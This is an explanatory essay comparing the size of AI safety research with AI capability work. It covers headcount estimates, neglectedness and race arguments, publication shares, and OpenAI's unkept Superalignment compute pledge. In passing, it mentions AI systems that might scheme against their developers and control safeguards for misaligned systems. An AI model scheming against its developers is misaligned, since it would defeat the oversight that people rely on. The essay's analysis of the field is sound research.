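# How small AI safety research is next to AI capability work, and whether a young field can borrow its methods

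## What is compared, and why the size of the gap matters

AI safety research is work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who write about it often note that it is much smaller than capability work, the research, engineering and spending meant to make AI systems able to do more. They usually compare a few hundred or a few thousand people, with a small share of the money, to a very large industry. Benjamin Hilton, introducing a 2022 profile of the problem by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimated that about 300 people were working directly on it. He added that some $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions went into advancing capabilities. The current version, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, raises the estimate to 1,100 people, with a guess that the true number may be closer to a few thousand.

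Every such ratio compares a count of safety work with something else, and depends on a definition of which work belongs on each side. What safety work is compared with varies more than the usual wording of the claim suggests. Hilton compares spending on safety with spending on capabilities. The newer profile compares its headcount with environmental work, where one charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. Both comparisons make the field look small, but only Hilton's is about the gap between safety and capability.

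AI safety can be defined narrowly or broadly. A narrow count includes only work on catastrophic risks, or on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Hilton's count was narrower still, including only people who worked directly on existential risk (human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity). It left out people still training for the field and the staff of 80,000 Hours itself. Even with this narrow definition, his 90 per cent confidence interval ran from about 100 people to about 1,500.

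A broad count also covers everyday failures of reliability and fairness, and sometimes privacy. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, defines AI safety research as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness (correct behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring, and alignment (making a system pursue what its developers or users intend). ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public policy research is unlikely to qualify under its rules. Hilton, by contrast, put about a third of his 300 people in strategy, policy and advocacy. The broad definition therefore leaves out some work that the narrow one includes. For example, someone who studies treaties against extinction risk belongs in Hilton's count but probably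 not in ETO's.

The border with capability work is harder to draw. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, is a safety method that also makes the model a more useful product, so a count could put it on either side. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that many safety properties are tied to general capability, closely enough that a company could advertise a larger model as progress on safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had already proposed judging safety research by whether it improves a system's safety relative to its capabilities, rather than merely raising both together. That test suits a single experiment, in which researchers can plot safety against accuracy, but it is much harder to apply to counts of staff or spending.

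The comparison also depends on the units used. Counts of people usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount. Compute is the computing power companies use to train, run and study AI models. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Safety funding is hard to compare with capital expenditure because a safety grant mostly pays current salaries, while a data centre lasts for years and much of its computing serves paying customers.

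Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general models. Gan assumes that the company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. These shares are not measurements, but they illustrate how much the ratio can depend on the denominator. Safety research gets a tenth as much compute as capability research, and a nineteenth as much as capability research and customers combined.

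### Neglectedness

Two arguments connect the size of the field to the case for enlarging it, and writers often treat them as one. The first is that one more person adds more to a neglected problem, meaning one that has few people or resources. If the people already in a field have taken the most promising projects, a newcomer has better projects to choose from in an empty field than in a crowded one. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from 80,000 Hours, accordingly scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a problem is ten times more neglected.

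Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea a formula, which he called the law of logarithmic returns. Let V be the value that a field has produced, N its size, and k and c constants. Then V = k ln N + c, and the value of one more person is the slope of that curve, k/N. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people, roughly what one series of counts gives for 2022 to 2025, therefore cuts the value of one more person to 400/1,100, or about 36 per cent, of what it was. The total still rises, but more and more slowly: to gain as much again as it gained between 400 and 1,100, the field would have to reach about 3,000. (Strictly, the law concerns all the resources invested so far. A headcount can stand in for them if the field has grown at a steady exponential rate.)

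The formula k/N does not include the number of capability researchers. If the AI industry doubled its workforce next year and the safety field stayed the same size, the formula would give the same value for one more safety researcher, unless the expansion changed k by making harm more likely or sooner. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) argued in a related technical report that if the world needs a solution early, people will have done less work on it by the deadline, so an extra unit of work is worth more than if the deadline were decades away.

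The formula rests on Cotton-Barratt's assumption that a field has many separate problems, that their difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, and that their benefits aren't strongly linked to their difficulty. Suppose ten problems take one person-year each, ten take ten, and ten take a hundred. Researchers who start with the easiest finish the first batch in 10 person-years, the next in another 100 and the last in another 1,000, and each batch yields roughly the same benefit. So every tenfold increase in effort produces roughly the same gain. Drug research seems to fit this pattern. The tally of new drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources devoted to finding them grew exponentially, although Cotton-Barratt allows that this may have other causes too.

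AI safety may be too young for the logarithmic pattern to apply. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in new ones. On a square-root curve, growth from 400 to 1,100 people reduces the value of adding one more to about 60 per cent of what it was. However, Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, which is an uncertain measure of progress.

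The picture also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others, as it would if alignment turned out to be a single problem with a single solution. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models such a case, in which all the value arrives when total effort reaches an unknown threshold D. If D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years as between 2,000 and 4,000, the chance that the next person-year crosses it falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of person-years already worked. The same formula then applies to expected value.

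A field can also be small for good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness is a weak guide where other actors have similar values, know the facts and behave fairly rationally, presumably because they would already have taken the good opportunities. AI companies probably do not fit that description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm may therefore leave useful safety work undone because others would get the benefit.

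### The race between safety and capability

In the race argument, the size of the capability effort matters directly, because safety researchers must solve the problem before capability outruns them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the race with two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier within the range. If capability work moves the frontier faster than safety work extends the range, the frontier will eventually pass it, however many safety researchers the developer employs. If the frontier moves slowly enough, a small safety team may be able to keep ahead of it.

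Faster AI development may also slow safety work. Researchers increasingly use AI systems in safety research, and the 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence) points out that if developers replace each generation of systems twice as quickly, researchers can use it for only half as long. Competition also draws human and AI labour towards capability work.

Fast capability work does not prove that the safety margin is shrinking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between consequential changes in deployed systems with the time people need to assess and respond to each change. Even if changes come faster than people can respond, the safety margin may not shrink, because the changes may be small, existing restrictions may already cover them, or the developer may delay deployment until better controls are ready.

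Faster safety research would not by itself rule out a dangerous race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop their technology while a safety threshold rises at a constant rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, both race at full speed. When the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, this equilibrium survives even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

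### Why neither argument gives a correct ratio

The neglectedness formula doesn't give the value of k. It describes how the value of one more person changes as the field grows, but that value could be enormous or trivial at any N. The race argument depends on how much movement a given amount of effort produces on each side. Suppose a company has 100 capability researchers for every safety researcher, and speed on each side grows with the square root of effort, the relation Gan uses for the effect of compute on capability research. If the two kinds of work are equally hard, the frontier moves ten times as fast as the safety range. If the same effort produces ten times as much movement in safety, the two move at the same speed even though the staffing ratio is still 100 to 1.

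Nobody has measured those rates. Carlsmith separates the features of the problem that people can't change, such as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers, from how competently people respond. He is uncertain how hard the problem is. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, which 80,000 Hours cites, most respondents rated alignment harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. These answers support an increase in safety research, but they don't establish how large it should be.

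*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) nonetheless called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper based this on the stakes, and the figure is best read as a judgement about priorities. Gan takes a more formal approach. In the baseline scenario, a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, much of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. But the 75 per cent is an assumption of the scenario, and extra safety compute helps relatively little if much of the safety knowledge would accumulate without it.

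### When a small share might be enough, or more effort wasted

Once one team publishes a safety method, every developer may be able to use it without repeating the research. Developers now use RLHF, for example, on most frontier models. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats safety research as a public good that even a company that had dropped out of the race could keep supplying. If safety results can be shared this easily, the field only needs to be large enough to make the discoveries, whatever the size of the industry that uses them.

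Using a known safety method still takes resources. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety measures take away from development, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to rivals that put speed first. A published method can therefore go unused. Ease of copying also gives safety no particular advantage, because capability methods are easy to copy too. The objection does weaken comparisons between safety researchers and an industry's whole workforce, since many of those workers build and sell products and discover nothing that a safety researcher would need to match.

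Extra effort might also be wasted because researchers cannot yet state the problem well, or because future systems will differ so much from present ones that today's methods will not work on them. Carlsmith quotes a stronger view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, whose leaders held in January 2024 that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. If they are right, k is close to zero for technical alignment, and it hardly matters how few people work on it.

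80,000 Hours replies that many critiques of current AI methods have not lasted, and that powerful systems may arrive before 2030, in which case they would probably share important features with today's. It also expects an established research community to be better prepared when they arrive, even if many of its early results are obsolete by then, and thinks some policy work will help whatever the systems look like. These are fair reasons to have a field, but they give less support for tripling its size at once. Stating a problem clearly is itself research, and it may require a few people working for a long time rather than many working briefly. If so, slowing capability work would help more than adding researchers. Carlsmith wants people to be able to slow AI development when safety requires it, but even assuming alignment is difficult, he disagrees with advocates who would abandon almost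 all technical safety research to campaign for a slowdown.

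## Counting the people who work on AI safety

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated the number at about 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. This replaced his earlier estimate of 300 people, which he had made in three or four hours. He presented the new figure as a better estimate of much the same number of people, not as evidence that the field had grown. He thought that about three quarters did technical research and that the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy.

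He estimated the new figure in three ways. First, he went through AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field, and judged how many people at each organisation worked directly on existential risk. His mean estimates were 196 FTEs in technical safety and 151 in governance and strategy. Second, he adapted a calculation by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic research, and got 580 and 100. Third, he regrouped Stephen McAleese's list of organisations, and got 267 and 81. He then took the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the three estimates for each category, which gave about 312 FTEs in technical safety and 107 in governance and strategy, a little over 400 in total.

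The technical estimates differ by a factor of three, probably because they include different amounts of university research. The one adapted from Leech has an interval from 125 to 1,848. Hilton spent about two days on the estimates and doubted that more time would help much, because much of the uncertainty is about what counts as working on the problem. He also estimated that roughly 800 people work in supporting roles, but the interval runs from 2 to 2,357, so that estimate is almost uninformative.

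In 2022, McAleese published a count of 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The total matches Hilton's 400, but the two are not independent because Hilton used McAleese's list as one of his three inputs. Readers also disputed the non-technical count. One reader cut an early version from 93 people to about 55, mainly by removing staff who did not work on AI safety or did no research. McAleese accepted some of the corrections but kept a figure of about 100.

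### The 2025 count

McAleese (2025) repeated the exercise in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all. He listed the organisations he could find, 70 technical and 45 non-technical in the first version, with the founding year, main topic and estimated staff of each. He searched for them with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and describes each final number as an intuitive guess. Nearly half of the staff estimates for technical organisations are multiples of five, which is consistent with guessing.

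Six organisations make up about a third of the active technical total. They are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), METR, which tests what frontier models can do (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire, an interpretability company (29). Miscounting one of these can change the total more than leaving out several small groups.

McAleese made such a mistake with Apart Research. His first version listed it twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row was the core team and the other its hackathon volunteers. McAleese said it was an error, and the corrected table has a single entry of 30. The technical total fell from 645 to 629, and the number at organisations still active fell from 620 to 604. He also raised the non-technical total from 489 to 500.

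The figures for the AI companies drew more criticism. McAleese gave OpenAI 15 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, Anthropic 40 and Meta 5. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another asked how the numbers could be so small. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. He conceded he might be undercounting, because the companies had grown quickly and many of their other staff may work on safety some of the time. Still, the four companies account for only 90 people in the table, so if he had missed half of their safety researchers, the technical total would rise to about 700.

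Counting more academics could change the total more. The table lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs. He added that many academics work more or less entirely on AI safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and that Chinese groups in particular were missing. The only technical group that the table places in China is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. The researcher suggested calling the result the number of people who work at AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he had measured this, and said he had used it as a proxy for the size of the field. A researcher who divides her time between general work on language models and new alignment methods would not appear in this count.

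The 2022 count partly covered this gap with a row of about 80 people for independent researchers, academics and participants in training programmes. The 2025 table has no such row and includes only a couple of named individuals. In a 2024 forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese wrote that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations, which would mean the gap was growing.

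The non-technical count may instead be too high. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people in the table, said that the centre covers a very broad range of topics in ethics, governance and the humanities. He guessed that a quarter of its work bore on the governance of transformative AI, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction in each case and might have overestimated it. Reducing both institutes to a quarter would remove 30 people, or 6 per cent of the non-technical total. The 50 people at the European AI Office could also be questioned, since it is a regulator whose duties go well beyond catastrophic risk. The technical count has a smaller problem of the same kind, because it includes organisations such as MATS, a training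 programme for new researchers, where some staff run the programme and do no research.

The technical count is probably too low for the whole field, and the non-technical count may be too high for a reader interested only in catastrophic risk.

### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted exponential curves to the technical data and found growth of 24 per cent a year for organisations and 21 per cent for FTEs, so the number of FTEs doubles about every 3.6 years. However, he had only each organisation's current staff figure and applied it to every year since the organisation began. His data therefore lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field that year, while McAleese's data gave about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

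The same assumption hides any growth inside existing organisations. The technical organisations in the corrected table that existed in 2022 have a total of 386 FTEs. Growth from 386 to 604 is only 16 per cent a year. Starting from the 300 people McAleese counted in 2022 gives 26 per cent, but then some of the apparent newcomers are people he missed in that count. The fitted 21 per cent falls between these two rates and is best treated as a rough estimate.

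McAleese also checked his 2022 forecast, which assumed that each organisation had started with one person and grown steadily to its size at the time. That assumption gives lower numbers for the past and a steeper curve, rising 28 per cent a year. The model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth fewer than the 604 he counted (620 before the correction). The prediction was too low because the fitted curve must have passed through about 230 in 2022, well below his own count of 300 that year. Growth of 28 per cent a year from 300 would have produced about 630 people by 2025, slightly more than he found, so the shortfall doesn't show that growth sped up.

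McAleese's figures for past years have also gone up. His 2022 data showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 data show more than 100 for the same year. A reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been working for years, and that the true number today is therefore probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese said the figures rose because he had included more organisations and changed his assumption about how they grow. Only the first reason supports the reader's extrapolation, because the new growth assumption raises the figures for past years but not the present total.

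Growth on the non-technical side is harder to estimate. McAleese found that a straight line fitted well, but he also reported growth of about 30 per cent a year, and adding the same number of people every year doesn't produce a constant percentage rate. His totals rise from 100 to 500 in three years, which would be about 70 per cent a year, but one reader had wanted to cut the starting figure almost in half. McAleese also counted the researchers on Google Scholar with the tag "AI governance", and found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, though, so the number using a fashionable term can grow faster than the number doing the work.

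### From 1,000 people to a few thousand

80,000 Hours now gives two figures that seem to conflict. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000 (control means safeguards that prevent disaster even if a system turns out to be misaligned). The organisation's profile of power-seeking AI gives a guess of a few thousand.

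80,000 Hours bases its figure of 1,000 on McAleese's estimate of 1,100, which includes 500 non-technical staff. Many of them work on policy or advocacy and do no research on alignment or control. By McAleese's numbers, at most the 600 technical staff do such research. The figure of a few thousand covers more risks. 80,000 Hours notes that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI, and it thinks McAleese undercounted because he included only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. So 600 technical staff at safety organisations, 1,100 total staff at those organisations, and a few thousand people working on major AI risks anywhere can all be reasonable estimates for the same year.

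Hilton's 2023 estimates give a rough idea of how much counting the missing academics could narrow the gap. His technical estimate with an allowance for academic research was about twice his estimate from McAleese's list. If that ratio still held, McAleese's technical count of 604 would become about 1,300, and adding McAleese's non-technical staff would bring the total to about 1,800. This is a long extrapolation from an uncertain ratio, but it makes "a few thousand" plausible. Some topics have very few people on any count, and 80,000 Hours believes that only tens work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power.

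No newer headcount seems to have replaced McAleese's. In spring 2026, people who study hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable figure for that year. They had better information about training, and one of them expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships during 2026. McAleese's growth rate would add only about 130 technical FTEs in a year. Both numbers could be right, since some people complete more than one fellowship and others return to university or take jobs elsewhere. But if even one fellow in five went on to full-time technical safety work, the field would be growing at about three times McAleese's rate.

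### How many capability researchers there are

Counts of capability researchers are usually much rougher than counts of safety researchers. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (March 2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 or more machine learning researchers, and gave the ratio as about 300 to 1. The 300 was a recent estimate of full-time technical safety researchers. For the 100,000, he started from the 30,000 participants at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning and judged that the whole field was plausibly at least three times as large. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, had already used a similar figure in 2022, when he compared more than 100,000 capability researchers with about 100 people in safety.

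Neither the attendance figure nor the guess measures how many people do capability work. The 2021 conference was online, so students and other listeners could attend cheaply. Many machine learning researchers apply existing methods to medicine or logistics, or study theory, and do little to advance the most capable systems. Some work on safety. McAleese objected to Todd's figure of 100,000 for a related reason. He would count only people who push the state of the art forward as capability researchers, which would make the number far lower.

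80,000 Hours estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI, a denominator closer to McAleese's definition. The estimate appears in a discussion of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. It is also a guess, and 80,000 Hours does not explain how it reached the number. The table shows the ratio for each pair of figures, using 3,000 for "a few thousand".

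| People working on safety | 10,000 frontier AI researchers | 30,000 conference participants | 100,000 machine learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (technical staff at safety organisations) | 1 to 17 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 167 |
| 1,100 (all staff at safety organisations) | 1 to 9 | 1 to 27 | 1 to 91 |
| 3,000 (anyone working on major AI risks) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 33 |

The most extreme ratio, 1 to 167, uses a narrow definition of safety researcher and a very broad one of capability researcher. If every machine learning researcher counts towards capability, whatever they work on, then researchers in robustness or fairness should arguably count towards safety, which would raise the safety figure far above 600. If only people who advance the state of the art count towards capability, the same test should apply to the 600, and nobody has tried to apply it. The most comparable figures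 in the table are probably the 600 technical safety staff and the 10,000 frontier researchers, although the 600 include academics who never work with frontier systems.

The dates don't match either. Aschenbrenner's ratio has gone from about 1:333 to 1:167, but only because McAleese's technical count doubled while the guess of 100,000 capability researchers stayed the same. The number of capability researchers has surely grown too. One of McAleese's readers estimated that it grew by 30 to 40 per cent a year, because OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and the annual number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. At that rate, a field of 30,000 people in 2021 would have had between 86,000 and 115,000 in 2025, so the choice of year could matter as much as the choice between the two larger denominators. The gap would also be widening, if safety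 really grew by only 21 per cent a year. But employee counts include sales and support staff, and McAleese's method cannot detect growth inside the safety teams of those same companies.

Some people prefer to compare AI safety with other large problems. One reader cited official statistics showing about 690,000 full-time equivalent green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023, and another objected that most of those are not research jobs. McAleese instead chose major scientific projects, giving about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 3,000 working on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He got all these figures from ChatGPT with web search. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.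 The comparison may also be too favourable, because the genome researchers knew from the start what a finished sequence would look like, while alignment researchers do not yet agree on what would count as a solution.

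## Safety staff and computing power inside the AI companies

McAleese had to guess how many safety researchers the AI companies employ because the companies don't publish the number. His readers disputed these guesses more than most of his other figures. Outsiders have tried to estimate the number from staff profiles, published research, and what former employees have told reporters about computing power.

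### Staff

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Olson, 2026) reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, that 373 people work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked for the estimate after the companies declined to give her figures.

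Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and defined safety work broadly. It counted people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also looked for safety staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (schemes that reward people for reporting flaws). McAleese's narrower definition helps explain why he counted 40 people at Anthropic and Glass.ai counted 119.

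The method can miss researchers whose profiles give only a job title, because there may be no public record of what they work on. It can also count people who report flaws through bug bounties, who are usually not employees, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that well over the estimated 119 staff worked mainly on reducing AI risks. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing. xAI did not reply.

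Anthropic's objection has some merit. In 2024, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought OpenAI might have been wrong to separate its main alignment team from the rest of its research. If a company moves ten alignment researchers into the teams that train its models, they may have more influence on the product, but an outsider counting the people on safety teams will find ten fewer. But a company that had simply cut its safety work could give the same explanation. Only internal figures, such as the hours each team spends on safety, could distinguish the two cases.

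The count of total staff is less reliable than the count of safety staff. A company's total includes people who sell products, answer customers and draft contracts, few of whom make models more capable. Google DeepMind, whose workforce Olson puts at about 4,000, also employs scientists who use AI to study subjects such as protein structure. If the four companies hired another 1,000 salespeople, the safety share would fall from 3.4 to 3.1 per cent without any change in research.

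If only a third of the 11,000 employees do capability research or engineering, the ratio of safety staff to capability staff is about 1 to 10. If Glass.ai also missed half of the safety staff, the ratio is about 1 to 5. Both assumptions are guesses chosen to favour the companies, and capability staff still outnumber safety staff several times over. The estimate therefore supports the claim that safety staff are a small minority, but the 3.4 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of how small that minority is.

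Olson's examples also show that headcount can be a poor measure of results. She notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude. She offers both as evidence that companies get a lot of publicity from small efforts. But the protein work was a major scientific advance, so a dozen people can evidently achieve a great deal with enough support from the rest of the company.

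Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave a much narrower count, one of the few from inside a company. He said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten people who had left, including the two heads of the company's alignment team. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by then, and he acknowledged that some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record but did not address the numbers. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenAI lost almost half of its specialists on long-term risk within months. That loss would hardly show in a broad count like Glass.ai's, where 14 people are less than 4 per cent of the safety total.

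### Published research

A company's publications are another sign of how it divides its effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He had Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how likely a publication was to be about safety at each point in time.

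The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, where much of the output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. It fell at Anthropic, in what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend". He had expected Anthropic to be well ahead, and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. He thought people might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally if they judged only recent output.

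The samples are small. OpenAI has 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The companies' confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap, so any ranking of them is doubtful. Rounding each paper's probability to a yes or no could also distort the result. Ten papers that each have a 40 per cent chance of being about safety would count as none, although the model's probabilities imply about four. A title is also often too short to show whether a project is about safety or capability. A paper on training a model to follow instructions could be about either or both.

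A reader pointed out that Finke had left out much of Anthropic's safety research, because Anthropic publishes many of its findings only on a separate alignment blog that Finke's program did not visit. The reader asked an AI model for examples, and it listed 15, including work on hidden traits that pass from one model to another through training data and an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Finke's sample averages only about 17 Anthropic posts a year, so 15 more could change the trend considerably. Most of the missing posts are recent, so adding them would raise the curve where it now falls. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would probably make a second version. Until someone adds the missing posts, the decline at Anthropic could be mainly a result of where the company publishes its work.

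Another reader objected that all three companies publish safety research fairly freely but rarely publish work that would help a competitor build a better model. Suppose a company runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 10 per cent of its capability work and 80 per cent of its safety work. Safety then accounts for eight of its 17 papers, or 47 per cent, but only 10 per cent of its research. Finke replied that he would expect at least the successful capability results to appear after about six months. The reader answered that companies hardly ever release research that improves their frontier models, and that only internal data could settle the question.

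This objection applies to the trends as well as the levels. If OpenAI became more secretive about its capability research while its safety work stayed the same, the safety share of its publications would rise. The opposite may have happened at Anthropic, where Finke suggests that the people behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may simply have begun to publish more. Google DeepMind publishes a large amount of scientific work that has little to do with language models, which lowers its safety share without adding to the capabilities of its frontier systems. Finke thought the DeepMind figure was the closest of the three to the true division of researchers' time, but that seems unlikely if most of the company's work on frontier models stays private.

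### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI is the only one of these companies known to have promised safety research a definite share of its computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it with vast amounts of compute to work on aligning stronger systems.

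In the opening paragraph of the announcement, OpenAI says it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Further down, it adds "over the next four years" and says the compute is for solving superintelligence alignment. The new team was its main bet, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. All of this was in addition to the money and effort it already spent on the safety of current products, such as ChatGPT.

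Reporters interpreted the promise differently at the time. The Decoder described it as 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. Some outside observers took the promise to mean 20 per cent of nearly all the compute OpenAI would have until 2027.

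The team itself apparently knew no more. According to the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one source said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings differ widely once a company's total compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its total every year, to 200, 400 and 800. The table shows what share of each year's total would go to alignment.

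| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

If a company's total compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed yearly amount that starts as a share s of the total falls to a share of s/g^(t−1) in year t. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 per cent of the total by the fourth year. Because the promise said "to date", OpenAI could keep it in full while giving alignment a smaller share of its compute every year.

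By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep even that promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

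The sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing shares in the company. But Leike also complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on future ones, and did not say how much compute the team had received.

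In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI based on internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Older chips do fewer calculations in the same time, so if the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller. The New Yorker also reported that Altman said his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

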